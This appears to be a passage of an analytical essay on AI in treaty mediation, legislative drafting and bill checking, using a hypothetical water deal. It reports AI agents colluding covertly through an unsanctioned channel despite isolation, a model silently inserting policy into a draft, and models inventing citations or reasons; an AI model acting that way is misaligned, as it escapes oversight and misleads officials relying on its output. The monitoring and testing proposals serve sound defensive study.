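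DiGiovanni's model has only two agents and no private information, so it doesn't describe the water talks closely. It still gives a good reason not to let agents make irrevocable commitments. Ministers should be able to relax a limit when the mediator reports that the demands are incompatible.

### Collusion

A channel that helps parties coordinate can also help some of them coordinate against the rest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule protects against one party lying alone, but two parties who lie together can defeat it. Suppose Lowland reports a benefit of 90 from the larger release instead of 75, and City reports 60 instead of 30. Either report alone is now enough to make the release of 40 look worthwhile, so the rule charges neither party anything. Upland receives 150, and the outside subsidy doubles from 75 to 150.

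Agents might also collude without their principals' knowledge, for example by trading favours across separate negotiations. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel, so telling agents not to communicate is not enough to prevent collusion.

The agents should run on separate systems connected only to the mediator, which should log every message. Testers can then change one agent's private instructions and see whether another agent's behaviour changes before any permitted message could have conveyed the change. They should also look for side channels such as shared files. These measures don't stop two ministers from privately agreeing to exaggerate, which is another reason to verify figures independently. Hostile text in the parties' submissions is a separate danger.

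### People with no seat

Giving City a seat fixed one omission, but there may be others. If a fishing village further downstream lost 12 from a release of 40 and nothing from a release of 30, the smaller release would be better overall, but the mediator would still propose 40.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that digital mediation could let far more of the people affected by a decision take part in deliberating on it. In their sketch of how this might work for 1,000 residents, the system finds common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statement produced at each level. But if three people at every table share an objection and each table's statement omits it, an objection held by 300 people is lost in the first round. The system should therefore pass minority objections up to the next level along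 with the agreed statements.

Even with more places, participants may not be represented equally. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Developers should measure the model's accuracy separately for these groups and let participants see and correct the preferences it attributes to them.

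Some affected people can't take part, including children and those who will live by the river in fifty years. An AI agent could speak for them, but nobody could confirm its mandate, and it might just repeat the model's assumptions. A human advocate with a public duty to them would at least be answerable for what she said. Before the talks begin, officials should publish a list of affected groups and say who represents each one, so that the fishing village can point out that it is missing.

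## Turning an agreed policy into legal text

Suppose the three ministers accept the mediator's terms. In a dry year, Upland will release an extra 40 million cubic metres of water in August if it gets two weeks' notice. Lowland will pay 55 million and City 15 million, in two instalments. The dam's operators can't apply these terms yet, because they don't know which years count as dry. A legislative drafter has to turn the terms into rules that the operators, and perhaps one day a judge, can use.

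### What a drafter does

Drafters start by asking questions. Henry Thring, who drafted bills for William Gladstone in the nineteenth century, recalled that the two of them would argue until they had settled a point. Suzannah Brecknell, who retells the story in Civil Service World, writes that such argument is still a key part of the job for UK parliamentary drafters.

Ward Hussey, the principal drafter of US tax law for much of the postwar period, worked in a similar way, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). Members of Congress might first discuss a proposal as a concept. Hussey then questioned their staff about the choices they had made, the consequences and the alternatives before he wrote the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began to require legislative language before it would consider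 a proposal, so a text could exist before anyone had worked out the policy. Language models make it much easier to produce the text first.

The drafter also has to find the law already in force. An older Reservoir Act might forbid Upland from letting the water fall below a certain level in summer, which could make the new duty impossible to obey in the years when it is needed most.

The drafter next chooses a legal form. "Upland will release water" can become a duty, which Lowland can enforce in court, or a power, which Upland may decide not to use. The two versions may differ by only one word, "must" or "may". A duty to pay also needs a sanction, such as interest on late payments. According to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, Wade Ballou, who led the US House of Representatives' drafting office until 2024, expects AI to miss such distinctions.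 He gives the example of choosing between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant.

A law's definitions determine whom it covers. The same article describes how a US bill that defines "state" as the fifty states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. If the water bill defines "Lowland" as the regional government, an irrigation district with its own intake may have no right to any of the water.

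Many bills also amend other Acts, and the instructions for doing so can be very literal. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a French amendment to raise a tax exemption for people who cycle or share cars to work. The amendment replaces the first "€500" in a particular paragraph of the tax code with "€600". If another law has already changed that first "€500", the instruction will alter a different sum or nothing at all.

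Finally, the drafter writes commencement rules, which set when the law takes effect, and transitional rules for matters already under way. If the water Act starts on 15 August in a dry year, somebody has to decide whether Upland owes the full 40 in the remaining two weeks.

### The water deal as a clause

A drafter who wrote down what the ministers agreed, and nothing else, might produce this:

> (1) In a dry year, Upland must release an additional 40 million cubic metres of water from the reservoir during August.
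>
> (2) Subsection (1) applies only if Upland has received at least two weeks' notice.
>
> (3) For that water, Lowland must pay Upland 55 million and City must pay Upland 15 million.
>
> (4) City may pay in two instalments.

The clause matches the deal but is almost useless, which is often a problem with short rules. In *The Loophole* (2025), the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal for drafters, Manfred Kohler examines an EU rule that businesses may sell only safe products. He lists dozens of questions it leaves open, including how likely an injury has to be, whether the seller must consider children who misuse the product, and who has the final say.

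In the water clause, the most money depends on how a dry year is defined. Suppose that over the past twenty years, rainfall fell below 60 per cent of the average in two years and below 75 per cent in six. Lowland would have paid 55 for the extra water in each dry year. The water would have been worth 75 to Lowland in the two driest years, a gain of 20 each time, but only 40 in the other four, a loss of 15 each time. A threshold of 60 per cent would therefore have given Lowland a total gain of 40, while a threshold of 75 per cent would have given it a total loss of 20.

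Somebody must also declare the year dry. Upland's minister could declare a dry year whenever her region needed the money, and Lowland's minister could refuse to whenever the price looked high. An independent weather office has neither incentive, but it might not publish its figures until September.

The reservoir may be too low to supply the full 40. If it can supply only 30, reducing the payments in proportion could favour Upland. Lowland would pay 41.25 and City 11.25. If the costs and benefits from the talks still apply, releasing 30 costs Upland 25 instead of 50, so Upland gains 27.5, compared with 20 for the full release. Upland then has a reason to find the reservoir too low, and City pays more than the 10 its water is worth to it. The ministers might prefer a steeper reduction in price, or no payment at all below some minimum.

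The clause doesn't set a due date for payment either. A common formula such as "within 30 days of the release" could require City to pay before its new financial year, which it objected to in the talks. Lowland may want to hold some money back until a gauge confirms the release. Subsection (1) also requires "additional" water without defining the normal amount, so Upland could cut its ordinary August flow by 40 and then release 40 more.

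### Filling a gap makes policy

A language model asked to write a complete clause might add this definition: "'Dry year' means a year in which the Minister determines that rainfall from January to June was less than 75 per cent of the long-term average." The definition sets the threshold, the months and who decides, and Lowland loses 60 over twenty years compared with the stricter threshold. A busy minister might well miss this because the sentence reads like ordinary legal detail. Adding it without asking would be making policy, whether the drafter was a model or a human.

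The system should list every gap in its instructions and return the list to the principals. Officials can test this by deleting ten decisions from the instructions for an existing Act, then counting how many the system lists and how many it fills in without comment. Every phrase that creates a right, duty or power should also cite the instruction that supports it, so that unsupported phrases are easy to spot.

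A workable rule is to return a gap to ministers when two reasonable answers would give different people water, money or power. The drafter can decide smaller points, such as the order of the subsections, alone. Drafters might otherwise object that they settle such points all the time and that ministers would get too many questions. The system can also attach two or three possible answers to each question, with an estimate of what the parties would lose under each.

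The list of questions has to go to all three ministers, because if only Upland's officials answered, Upland could rewrite the deal. Some questions will reopen the bargaining. For example, Lowland might accept a threshold of 75 per cent if it paid less in the milder years, and the mediator would then have to work out the amount.

Sometimes negotiators leave a term vague because they could not have agreed on a precise one, and a drafter who insists on an answer may destroy the deal. Vagueness still has a real drawback. Courts can take decades to settle what a short rule means, which is why Kohler would generally prefer more detail. When the ministers want to leave a gap open, the list should record that choice and who will fill the gap later. If they leave "dry year" to secondary legislation, for example, a government department may write the definition. In the UK the relevant department generally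 drafts such rules, as Smith (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Legislative Drafting*.

### Finding the missing questions

Roy Lee, a drafter in Guernsey, once asked a language model for a law banning a breed of dog and found no obvious errors in the result. He realised that he could check what the model had written but had no way to see what it had left out. In the same issue of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's journal, he describes using models to list the policy questions that someone must answer before drafting begins.

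Lee gave 12 models the same two short prompts about a law to set up citizens' assemblies on climate policy. Their answers raised 71 topics that he thought might deserve a provision. Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the most, 42, and Grok 2 the fewest, 25. He repeated the exercise with 11 models and a sales tax, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised 52 of 71 topics and the weakest model raised 17. He took about two days to turn the first set of answers into a checklist of 65 questions. About 15 years earlier, he had spent six weeks on a similar list for a postal law, when he had to read other countries' laws himself.

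Lee scored the answers alone and says that another drafter might rank the models differently. All the models are also old by now. A more basic limit is that the 71 topics include only those that at least one of the 12 models raised, so the best model's real coverage was probably lower than 42 out of 71. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason to combine several models and to have an experienced drafter add to their list.

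Spotting a gap is easier when someone has already written down what the document needs. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) tested GPT-4o by giving it the requirements for a letter to a landlord, a sale contract and an employment contract, with five flawed texts for each. The model's questions covered everything missing from all five letters, all five employment contracts and four of the five sale contracts. The test used only a few simple documents, but the result suggests that a government could improve its gap lists by keeping a standard checklist for each kind of bill and having the model compare the instructions with it.

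### From answers to a draft

Once the ministers have answered the list, a drafting system needs several programs working in sequence. A search program takes the subject of the bill and a date, and retrieves the relevant law from a database that records when each version of each provision was in force.

*Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs to Support and Monitor Legislative Systems* (Colombo, 2024) describes such a search for Italian law. A language model extracts topics from a proposed title and adds related ones. The program then looks for laws in force whose text is similar in meaning, and counts which provisions those laws most often cite as their legal basis. Colombo planned to test whether the search found the provisions that recent laws actually cite, but reported no results. Such a search could miss a relevant law, since a fisheries Act that sets a minimum "flow" may never mention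 a reservoir. Counting citations also favours widely cited provisions over the one that matters here. If the database is a month out of date, the bill may amend wording that is no longer in the law.

A language model then writes the text from the ministers' answers and the provisions that the search found, preferably by filling in a fixed form with separate fields for definitions, duties, powers, sanctions and commencement. The form must let the model enter "no instruction", because it may otherwise fill an empty field with something invented, such as a fine that nobody discussed. The model may also change wording that it should keep. The employment contract that Lauritsen and Westermann used came from a template with prescribed wording, and only one of GPT-4o's five corrected versions complied with the instructions, although none contained an invented fact. Legislation often repeats a phrase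 because courts have already settled what it means, and replacing it with a smoother phrase can lose that meaning.

References to other law need particular care. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) tested a system that wrote commentaries on the German Civil Code from 4,555 court rulings. An expert who did not know which model wrote each text gave the best version 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, structure and logical order, but citations remained the main weakness. A drafting system should therefore copy each citation from the database record instead of having the model generate it.

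Another program labels each part of the draft so that other software can distinguish a definition from a duty. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) explains that Akoma Ntoso, an international format for legal documents, supplies labels, a convention for naming each document and guidelines for drafting. The program needs a draft with a clear structure. It can fail without a visible error, because a file can follow every rule of the format and still attach City's right to pay in instalments to Lowland's payment.

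With these labels, the system can store a cross-reference as a link to a provision rather than as a typed number. If the legislature inserts a new section 3, the old section 3 becomes section 4 and references to it change automatically. To do this, the program needs a permanent identifier for every provision and a record of which version the drafter meant. Even a working link can point to the wrong provision. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, told Politico that incorrect references are a sure way to introduce thousands of bugs into the legal system. Language models are a poor check on references because they often do badly on questions that depend on applying a definition or following a cross-reference, according to the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office's *Artificial Intelligence and legislation*.

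At the end, a comparison program applies the bill to the current law and shows what would change. This is useful for long bills. The US defence bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee and 1,484 when it left the House, after members had agreed to 338 amendments (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*).

The House already has a comparison tool. Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills?* (2019) reported that the drafting office's staff still had to check an early version for accuracy. The current tool returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence, according to The Next Web. That is much better than guessing, and the rest of the system should do the same. But the tool depends on files in the right format, and Burke's office was having to help convert the US Code so that the tool would keep working after a change of standard. The tool also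 shows changes in wording but not in effect, so if a bill alters the definition of "dry year", a dozen other sections may change in meaning with none of their words marked.

Only the writing stage clearly needs a language model. Gesnouin and colleagues report that the French tax authorities used simpler tools on a finance bill with about 5,400 amendments, automatically routing 94 per cent of them to officials in under ten minutes. Simple text matching also identified an existing counterpart for about one-sixth of the amendments. Officials can test such programs on past bills to see exactly where they go wrong.

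### How good the drafts are

It is hard to find a study in which professional drafters compare whole statutes written by machines with those written by people, but there are complaints from drafters and tests on other kinds of document.

The complaints come mainly from the US House, where staff and outside groups now use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills and send them to the drafting office. One person who has advised the office told Politico that fixing these bills takes longer than writing them from scratch, though nobody seems to have measured the time spent. Requests to the office rose only 5.7 per cent over the first 13 months of this Congress compared with the same period of the last one, but each request may take longer. In testimony in March 2026, Burke wrote that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review, whether people or computers produced it. The trouble may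 therefore be partly that the text arrives before anyone has asked Hussey's questions.

Drafting together is also the main way the office teaches staff to understand and explain legislation, according to Burke. Staff who have a chatbot write the bill may miss this training. Since 2025, clients who bring their own text have been able to ask the office to format it without legal review. A machine-written bill formatted this way could look professionally drafted.

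Working drafters judged France's LLaMandement, but the system summarises amendments and does not write law. The finance ministry built it by further training LLaMA, an open language model, on 15,397 amendments paired with officials' summaries. Ten tax drafters scored summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written them. The system's summaries averaged 15.1 out of 20, while the drafters' own averaged 16.5. A larger LLaMA model, given a few examples but no special training, averaged 15.5. Scores varied widely around these averages.

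AI summaries do much worse under a stricter standard. The US Congressional Research Service, which analyses bills for Congress, found that they met its accuracy standards only about 3 per cent of the time, according to Govly's (2026) summary of a June hearing. The two results may be compatible, since a summary with one wrong figure can earn a good average score and still fail the stricter standard, which is the relevant one for a statute.

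Models also do worse when a bill is unusual. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared AI-written reasons for Romanian bills with the official ones. Leading models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning, though another model did the scoring. The leading models did well on bills that followed a standard pattern but gave plausible, unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones. A three-way water bargain is closer to the unusual kind, and a model that invents the reasons for a clause could easily invent the clause's contents too.

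The gap between style and legal substance was widest in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on writing judgments for a Polish professional exam. The models did exceptionally well on style and language, but all of them scored zero for their use of legal provisions. Writing a judgment involves applying law to facts rather than drafting legislation, but a drafter also has to know which provisions apply.

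Contracts are closer to statutes because both set out duties, exceptions and remedies. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, collected 8,956 contract clauses from four small, cheap models. They graded each clause by its worst defect, so good grammar could not make up for an unenforceable term. They found that 23.9 per cent of the clauses were ready to use, and about 59 per cent were ambiguous, incomplete or possibly unenforceable. The share ready to use ranged from 9.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 42.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano.

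These percentages should not be applied to legislation. The prompts deliberately targeted known weaknesses, and stronger models would probably do better. AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite itself, did the grading, and people checked about a tenth of the results. Statutes are also harder in some ways, since they must fit with all existing law and bind people who never signed them. The kind of failure probably does carry over, because a polished clause with a missing exception is also what worried Lee.

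George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) is more hopeful. The university's researchers used ChatGPT and Grok to analyse a US defence procurement bill and suggest improvements, and the university calls the results promising. But it was describing its own researchers' work, and detailed notes on an existing bill don't show that AI can draft a sound new one. UK officials most commonly use AI to check and criticise drafts, according to Thomas-Symonds's parliamentary answer *Cabinet Office* (2026).

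A drafting office could run a proper trial without much difficulty. It would give the same instructions, with some decisions missing, to drafters working alone and to drafters using an AI system. Other drafters, not knowing which drafts had been written with the system, would revise them all to the office's usual standard. The office would record the total hours spent drafting and revising, and count the policy choices that nobody had referred back to the client.

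## Checking a draft for errors, gaps and loopholes

A complete water bill that includes the ministers' answers may still cite a repealed Act or use one word in two senses. It may also work exactly as its drafters intended and ruin someone they failed to consider. Programs can look for all of these faults, but they find some far more reliably than others. The quick checks should come first, because there is no point in simulating the effects of a clause that refers to the wrong section.

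### Citations

A program can check whether a cited law exists by looking up its title, section and date in the official database, without using a language model. Officials at the European Parliament have already reported a surge of amendments written with AI, some of which cite rules that do not exist, according to AGI's *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026).

Checking whether a real provision supports a claim is harder. The water bill might cite section 12 of the Reservoir Act as the source of Upland's power to release water in August, even though section 12 covers only emergencies. A language model can assess whether the section supports the claim and quote the words it relied on. An ordinary program can then confirm that those words are in the Act. This will catch an invented quotation, but it won't show whether the model misread a real one.

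Earlier systems were unreliable even with access to a legal database. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools made things up in 17 to 33 per cent of queries, although their makers had promised no invented citations. Today's tools may do better, but an undetected error can spread, because other agents may later retrieve the faulty clause and use it as a template.

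False legal claims also take much longer to refute than to produce. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, described a member who had asked ChatGPT for legal advice. According to AGI, he said the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove that its answer was wrong. Part of the difficulty may be that one search can find a law that supports a claim, while showing that no law does can take many. A parliament's legal office could therefore decline to examine a legal claim until its author supplies the provision and the exact passage.

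### The Estonian gambling tax

Once the citations are right, a program can check whether the bill uses its terms consistently. In Estonia, one wrong term left online casinos owing no gambling tax for 2026. On 3 December 2025 parliament passed a bill to lower the tax from 6 to 4 per cent in yearly steps of half a point, but the clause for 2026 applied the new rate only to "skill games" and left out games of chance.

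Annely Akkermann, who chairs the finance committee, said that she, ministry lawyers, committee staff and everyone else "all the way up to the president" had read the bill. ERR News' *Legislative error exempts Estonia's online casinos from paying tax in 2026* (2026) also reports that the provisions for later years were correct. A program that compared the clauses for different years could have detected that one covered fewer games.

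The mistake cost about €2 million a month, according to Stokel-Walker. Parliament had approved a correction by 11 February, and SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) put the potential loss at about €4 million. A gambling operator's lawyer, who could have kept quiet, found the error first, according to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, an article based on reporting by WIRED.

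After the error became public, Luukas Ilves, a former government technology official, gave the law and its amendment to Claude and Gemini and asked whether they contained inconsistencies. Both found the problem immediately. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Ilves knew the law had an error and asked about that type of error. A fair test would give the models several hundred bills, most of them sound, and the person recording the answers would not know which bills were faulty.

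Ilves then spent a few hours building Apsakaleidja, or "Mistake Finder", which reads every bill on the parliament's website. It looks for misused terms, broken references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum, according to ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*. ERR News' reports show that Ilves built the tool after the casino loophole was found, although Stokel-Walker's account suggests that the tool revealed it. *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that officials told Ilves they had since used the tool to correct slips in bills they were working on.

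The tool's weakness is that it flags too much. Assodigitale reports that it rated 102 of the 112 bills on its list as high risk. Ilves himself called some of these warnings "very pedantic". If a committee had time to study only ten bills closely, the ratings would barely help it choose which ones.

### How many flags are real errors

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the water bill and the laws it amends contain 1,000 cross-references, of which 10 are wrong. A checker catches 9 of the 10 and flags 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones, or about 50.

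| | Wrong references | Correct references | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

The checker catches 90 per cent of errors, but only about 15 per cent of its flags are real errors. It is still worth having because, at five minutes per reference, a drafter can check the 59 flags in about five hours, while checking all 1,000 references would take 83. But she will dismiss five flags for every one that matters, and she may start dismissing them out of habit.

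Reducing false alarms would help her most. If the checker mistakenly flagged 1 per cent of correct references instead of 5, she would have about 19 flags, and nearly half would be real. More careful drafting would lower the share of flags that are real. If only one of the thousand references were wrong, the original checker would still raise about 50 false alarms.

An office buying a checker should therefore ask for both the share of errors it catches and its false-alarm rate, measured on the office's own past bills. A supplier that advertises only "90 per cent of errors caught" has left out the false-alarm rate, which determines how much work the tool creates.

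### Conflicts with other law and rules as code

Apsakaleidja checks bills without comparing them with the rest of Estonian law, so it can't detect contradictions with other Acts. A language model can attempt the comparison, but the result may depend on the prompt. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a known inconsistency in the US tax code. The model found it with only one of three kinds of prompt, and struggled without expert guidance.

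The study recommends using a language model to help translate the statute into formal rules in Prolog, and using the Prolog program to do the checking. Prolog is a programming language in which a computer derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. The program always gives the same answer to the same question.

Rules as code means writing a legal rule as a program that works out the rule's result for any given facts. Catala, a programming language made for this purpose, lets a programmer and a lawyer put the code for each provision beside its text, and write a general rule separately from its exceptions, as statutes usually do. The method suits tax rules, benefit rules and others that consist mostly of arithmetic and conditions.

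The translation can go wrong. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme point out in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) that it may need a legal expert because it forces people to make hidden assumptions explicit. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) found that even the larger models it tried did not translate legal rules well enough. An office could have two teams independently encode the same clause and then run both programs on the same facts. Different results would show the drafter that either one team made a mistake or the clause has two possible meanings.

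### Three cases for the water clause

Suppose the ministers define a dry year as one in which "the competent authority" finds that rainfall from January to June was below 60 per cent of the average for the previous twenty years. A program for the clause would be short:

If declared rainfall is less than 0.6 times the average and Upland has had at least 14 days' notice, the release is 40, Lowland pays 55 and City pays 15. Otherwise, the release and both payments are 0.

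The ministers should write down the result they expect in each test case before anyone runs the program. Otherwise they may accept whatever it produces.

**Rainfall exactly at the threshold.** If the average is 500 millimetres, the threshold is 300. A gauge reading of 300 is not below the threshold, so Upland releases nothing. If the drafter had written "60 per cent or less", Upland would have had to release the full 40 and would have received 70 million. If the weather office publishes whole millimetres, rainfall of 299.6 also appears as 300, and the year no longer counts as dry. The drafter can specify the rounding in a sentence, but the ministers might prefer to avoid the abrupt change by letting the release grow gradually as rainfall falls from 320 to 280.

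The clause can fail when two dry years come in a row. In the first year rainfall is 250, and the clause works. That year then replaces an older one with 500 in the twenty-year average, so the average drops to 487.5 and the threshold to 292.5. In the second year rainfall is 295, which would have counted as dry a year earlier but no longer does, so Lowland gets no extra water in the middle of a drought. Using the average of a fixed period would prevent this.

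The fix reveals a conflict with the minimum water level in the Reservoir Act. Upland now owes 40 for the second August, but the reservoir has not refilled and holds only 25 above that level. A program that encodes only the water bill would not find this conflict, and a reader comparing the two texts might miss it because they conflict only when the reservoir is low. The ministers have to decide which duty takes priority.

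The bill does not name the competent authority, so Upland appoints its own water agency. The main gauge shows 310, but the agency includes several drier mountain gauges and declares a dry year at 290. The program correctly derives that Upland must release 40 and receive 70. Upland gains 20 from the release, and Lowland loses 15, as it does in any milder year.

The program calculates correctly from a biased input, so testers should list every fact it needs, who supplies each one, and whether that supplier gains from the answer. The bill should name an independent weather office, specify which gauges count, and give Lowland a short period to challenge the figure.

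### Words a program cannot settle

Many rules depend on open terms. Suppose the bill lets Upland hold back water when that is "reasonably necessary to protect the dam". A programmer can add a yes-or-no field for whether the step was reasonably necessary, but somebody still has to decide which answer is correct.

The programmer could instead replace the phrase with a number and let Upland hold back water whenever the reservoir is below 20 metres. That would make the rule computable but change what it allows. If the dam cracked while the reservoir was at 25 metres, and a sudden release might widen the crack, Upland would have no right to wait. Legislatures often choose a word like "reasonable" because they can't list every such danger in advance.

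A program should leave the open term unresolved, show the result under each answer, and record that a person must decide. If Upland owes 40 when the answer is "no" and nothing when it is "yes", the ministers can at least see that a debt of 40 depends on the meaning of one adverb.

### Looking for loopholes

Even a clause that passes every test case may fail when someone can profit from evading it. Suppose payment depends on a gauge at the dam. Upland could release 40 past the gauge and let its farmers pump 10 back out downstream. Lowland and City would pay the full price but receive only 30. Moving the gauge to Lowland's border would stop this, but City draws its water above the border, so it could take more than its share and leave Upland to make up the difference.

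*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) works out how firms might get round the European Union's AI Act, drawing on work that compares legal loopholes with software vulnerabilities. Models can do some of the searching for loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues took 32 real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained a fairly small open model to get the best outcome it could under each regulation, without telling it to look for loopholes. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated what each plan would achieve. Whenever a loophole worked, the system added a rule to close it before the next attempt.

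The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the known loopholes, and about 91 per cent of its strategies matched a known loophole. The same model without the training found 54 per cent with the same number of attempts. Most of the benefit therefore came from making many attempts, which a drafting office could do without training a model.

Gemini 3 Flash also judged which strategies matched a known loophole, so its errors could affect both the simulation and the score. Human annotators checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 93. That is good support for the matching, but it doesn't show that the strategies would work in a real economy. The known loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, which the models may have read in training. Liu, Mou and colleagues invented 40 settings partly to address this, but the 61 per cent figure comes from the real settings.

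After loopholes were closed, the model found subtler ones, much as City would if the gauge moved to the border. A drafter should therefore search again after every fix. She may never eliminate every loophole, so she should expect to stop when the remaining ones are too small or too risky to exploit.

Models are much worse at rejecting loopholes that don't work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected 36 US tax-avoidance strategies and changed one step in each so that it had to fail. A tax expert would have rejected them all. When asked whether the strategies were potentially viable, OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. All three models rejected every strategy when asked whether it was correct, a stricter standard, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues had rewritten the broken steps until they did. That result therefore doesn't show how the models would do on new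 cases.

False loopholes take longer to dismiss than false cross-references. If a drafter needs two hours to dismiss each one, a list of 200 would take her ten weeks. The models date from 2025, and later ones may be better at judging loopholes. An older model, o1-preview, produced a tax strategy that appeared to be new and workable, so a long list of bad suggestions may still contain one that a government would very much want to know about.

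### Predicting effects

A law can also turn out badly even if it has no errors or loopholes. In November 2026 the Estonian parliament's finance committee proposed keeping the gambling tax at 5.5 per cent and dropping the remaining cuts, after revenue fell short of forecasts (Johnny K., 2026, *Estonia Proposes Freezing Online Gambling Tax at 5.5%*). Checking the law's wording could not have revealed the shortfall, because the text did not include the forecasts.

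Some researchers hope to predict such effects by simulating a society. In *Law in Silico* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues created 10,000 agents with ages, incomes, education and other traits drawn from four countries' statistics. Each agent faced a tempting situation, such as a chance to shoplift from a luxury store, and chose among two legal options and one illegal one. The researchers compared the share of agents who broke the law with recorded crime.

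The Qwen2.5 results look impressive for three of the countries. In Country A, 0.25 per cent of agents committed assault, against a recorded rate of 0.26 per cent. But in Country D the simulated rate was about 70 times the recorded one. With the other model, Llama 3.3, 12 per cent of Country A's agents committed assault, about 46 times the recorded rate, as did 36 per cent of Country C's, where the recorded rate was 0.01 per cent.

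Wang and colleagues attribute the excess in developing countries to unreported crimes. That may explain some of it, but Country A is developed, and underreporting can't explain why two models disagree so much about the same people. More fundamentally, the simulation measures how many agents offend in one invented scene, while the statistics count recorded crimes per head, so even a close match could be a coincidence.

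Once Qwen2.5's agents were told that serious consequences were likely, none of them committed any of the three crimes. Real people commit crimes that carry long prison sentences, so a government that relied on this result would badly overestimate how much a harsher penalty would deter crime.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a company and three workers over four months, with six runs for each legal arrangement. When new laws closed one way of exploiting the workers, the company found another. The workers were better off on average under an evolving legal system than under no law, with welfare scores of 67.5 and 58.8. These results are believable, but the researchers did not compare them with any real labour market.

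For the water bill, a simulation might suggest that Lowland's farmers would plant crops that need more water once they could count on extra supply, which would make the next drought worse. Officials could usefully investigate that risk, but the simulation would not show how many farmers would switch. Before a government uses a simulator's numbers, it should test the simulator on laws whose effects economists have already measured. Those laws should have taken effect after the model's training ended, so that it can't reproduce the outcomes from its training data.

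### When the checker shares the drafter's mistakes

A copy of the drafting model may miss the same problems as the original. Kazakhstan's AI-Quryltai also runs this risk if its modules share a model. Suppose a model makes 100 serious mistakes in a year's bills. A checker that misses one mistake in ten, regardless of the cause, would let 10 through. But if 40 of the mistakes come from flaws that the checker shares, such as counting days of notice incorrectly, it would miss those 40 and a tenth of the other 60, letting 46 through.

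Existing studies do not make clear how large this problem is. In Narayanan and Singh's test of contract clauses, the grading panel included Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but still rated that model's clauses worst, so it did not obviously favour a member's work. But the panel may still have missed defects that Gemini could not recognise.

A drafting office can measure whether its checker misses the drafting model's errors more often than planted ones. Its lawyers would plant errors in sound bills, and separately collect errors that people had found in the model's work. If the checker caught 90 per cent of the planted errors but only half of the model's, the office would know that it needed a different checker.

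A model from another company would probably help, though companies train their models on much of the same text. Ordinary programs, such as the database lookup and the encoded rule, are more useful as a second check because they fail for different reasons. The checker should also see the clause and the ministers' instructions, but not the drafting model's explanation of why the clause is right. In Blair-Stanek and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 judged 33 of the 36 original tax strategies correct when it had an expert's supporting analysis, and only 22 without it. The analysis may have helped Claude understand the strategies, but a wrong explanation could be just as persuasive.

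### What 300 clean drafts would prove

Suppose a drafting system passes all these checks on 300 bills, and experts find no serious error in any of them. That sounds close to proof that the system is safe. But if it made a serious error in 1 per cent of bills, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Finding no serious errors in about 300 drafts rules out error rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. At a 1 per cent error rate, a legislature that passed 100 bills a year could expect one serious error annually. Testers would need about 3,000 drafts without a serious error to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent.

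The calculation also assumes that the drafts are independent and that the experts would notice every serious error. Three hundred regulations written from one template may be closer to a single test than to 300. If the experts would notice only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent. Their ability to notice errors is doubtful, since every official who read Estonia's gambling bill missed a serious error in it.

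## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

After the automated checks, an official still has to read the water bill and decide whether to approve it. Her approval means little unless she has time to read the bill, the expertise to see what is wrong with it, access to its sources, the power to reject it, and a reason to look for problems. Nobody can tell from her signature alone whether she had all of these.

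### Approval without review

Time is an easily measured limit on human review. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a US court can give the creditor a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each case file, which averages 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited a random sample of 92 requests. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over.

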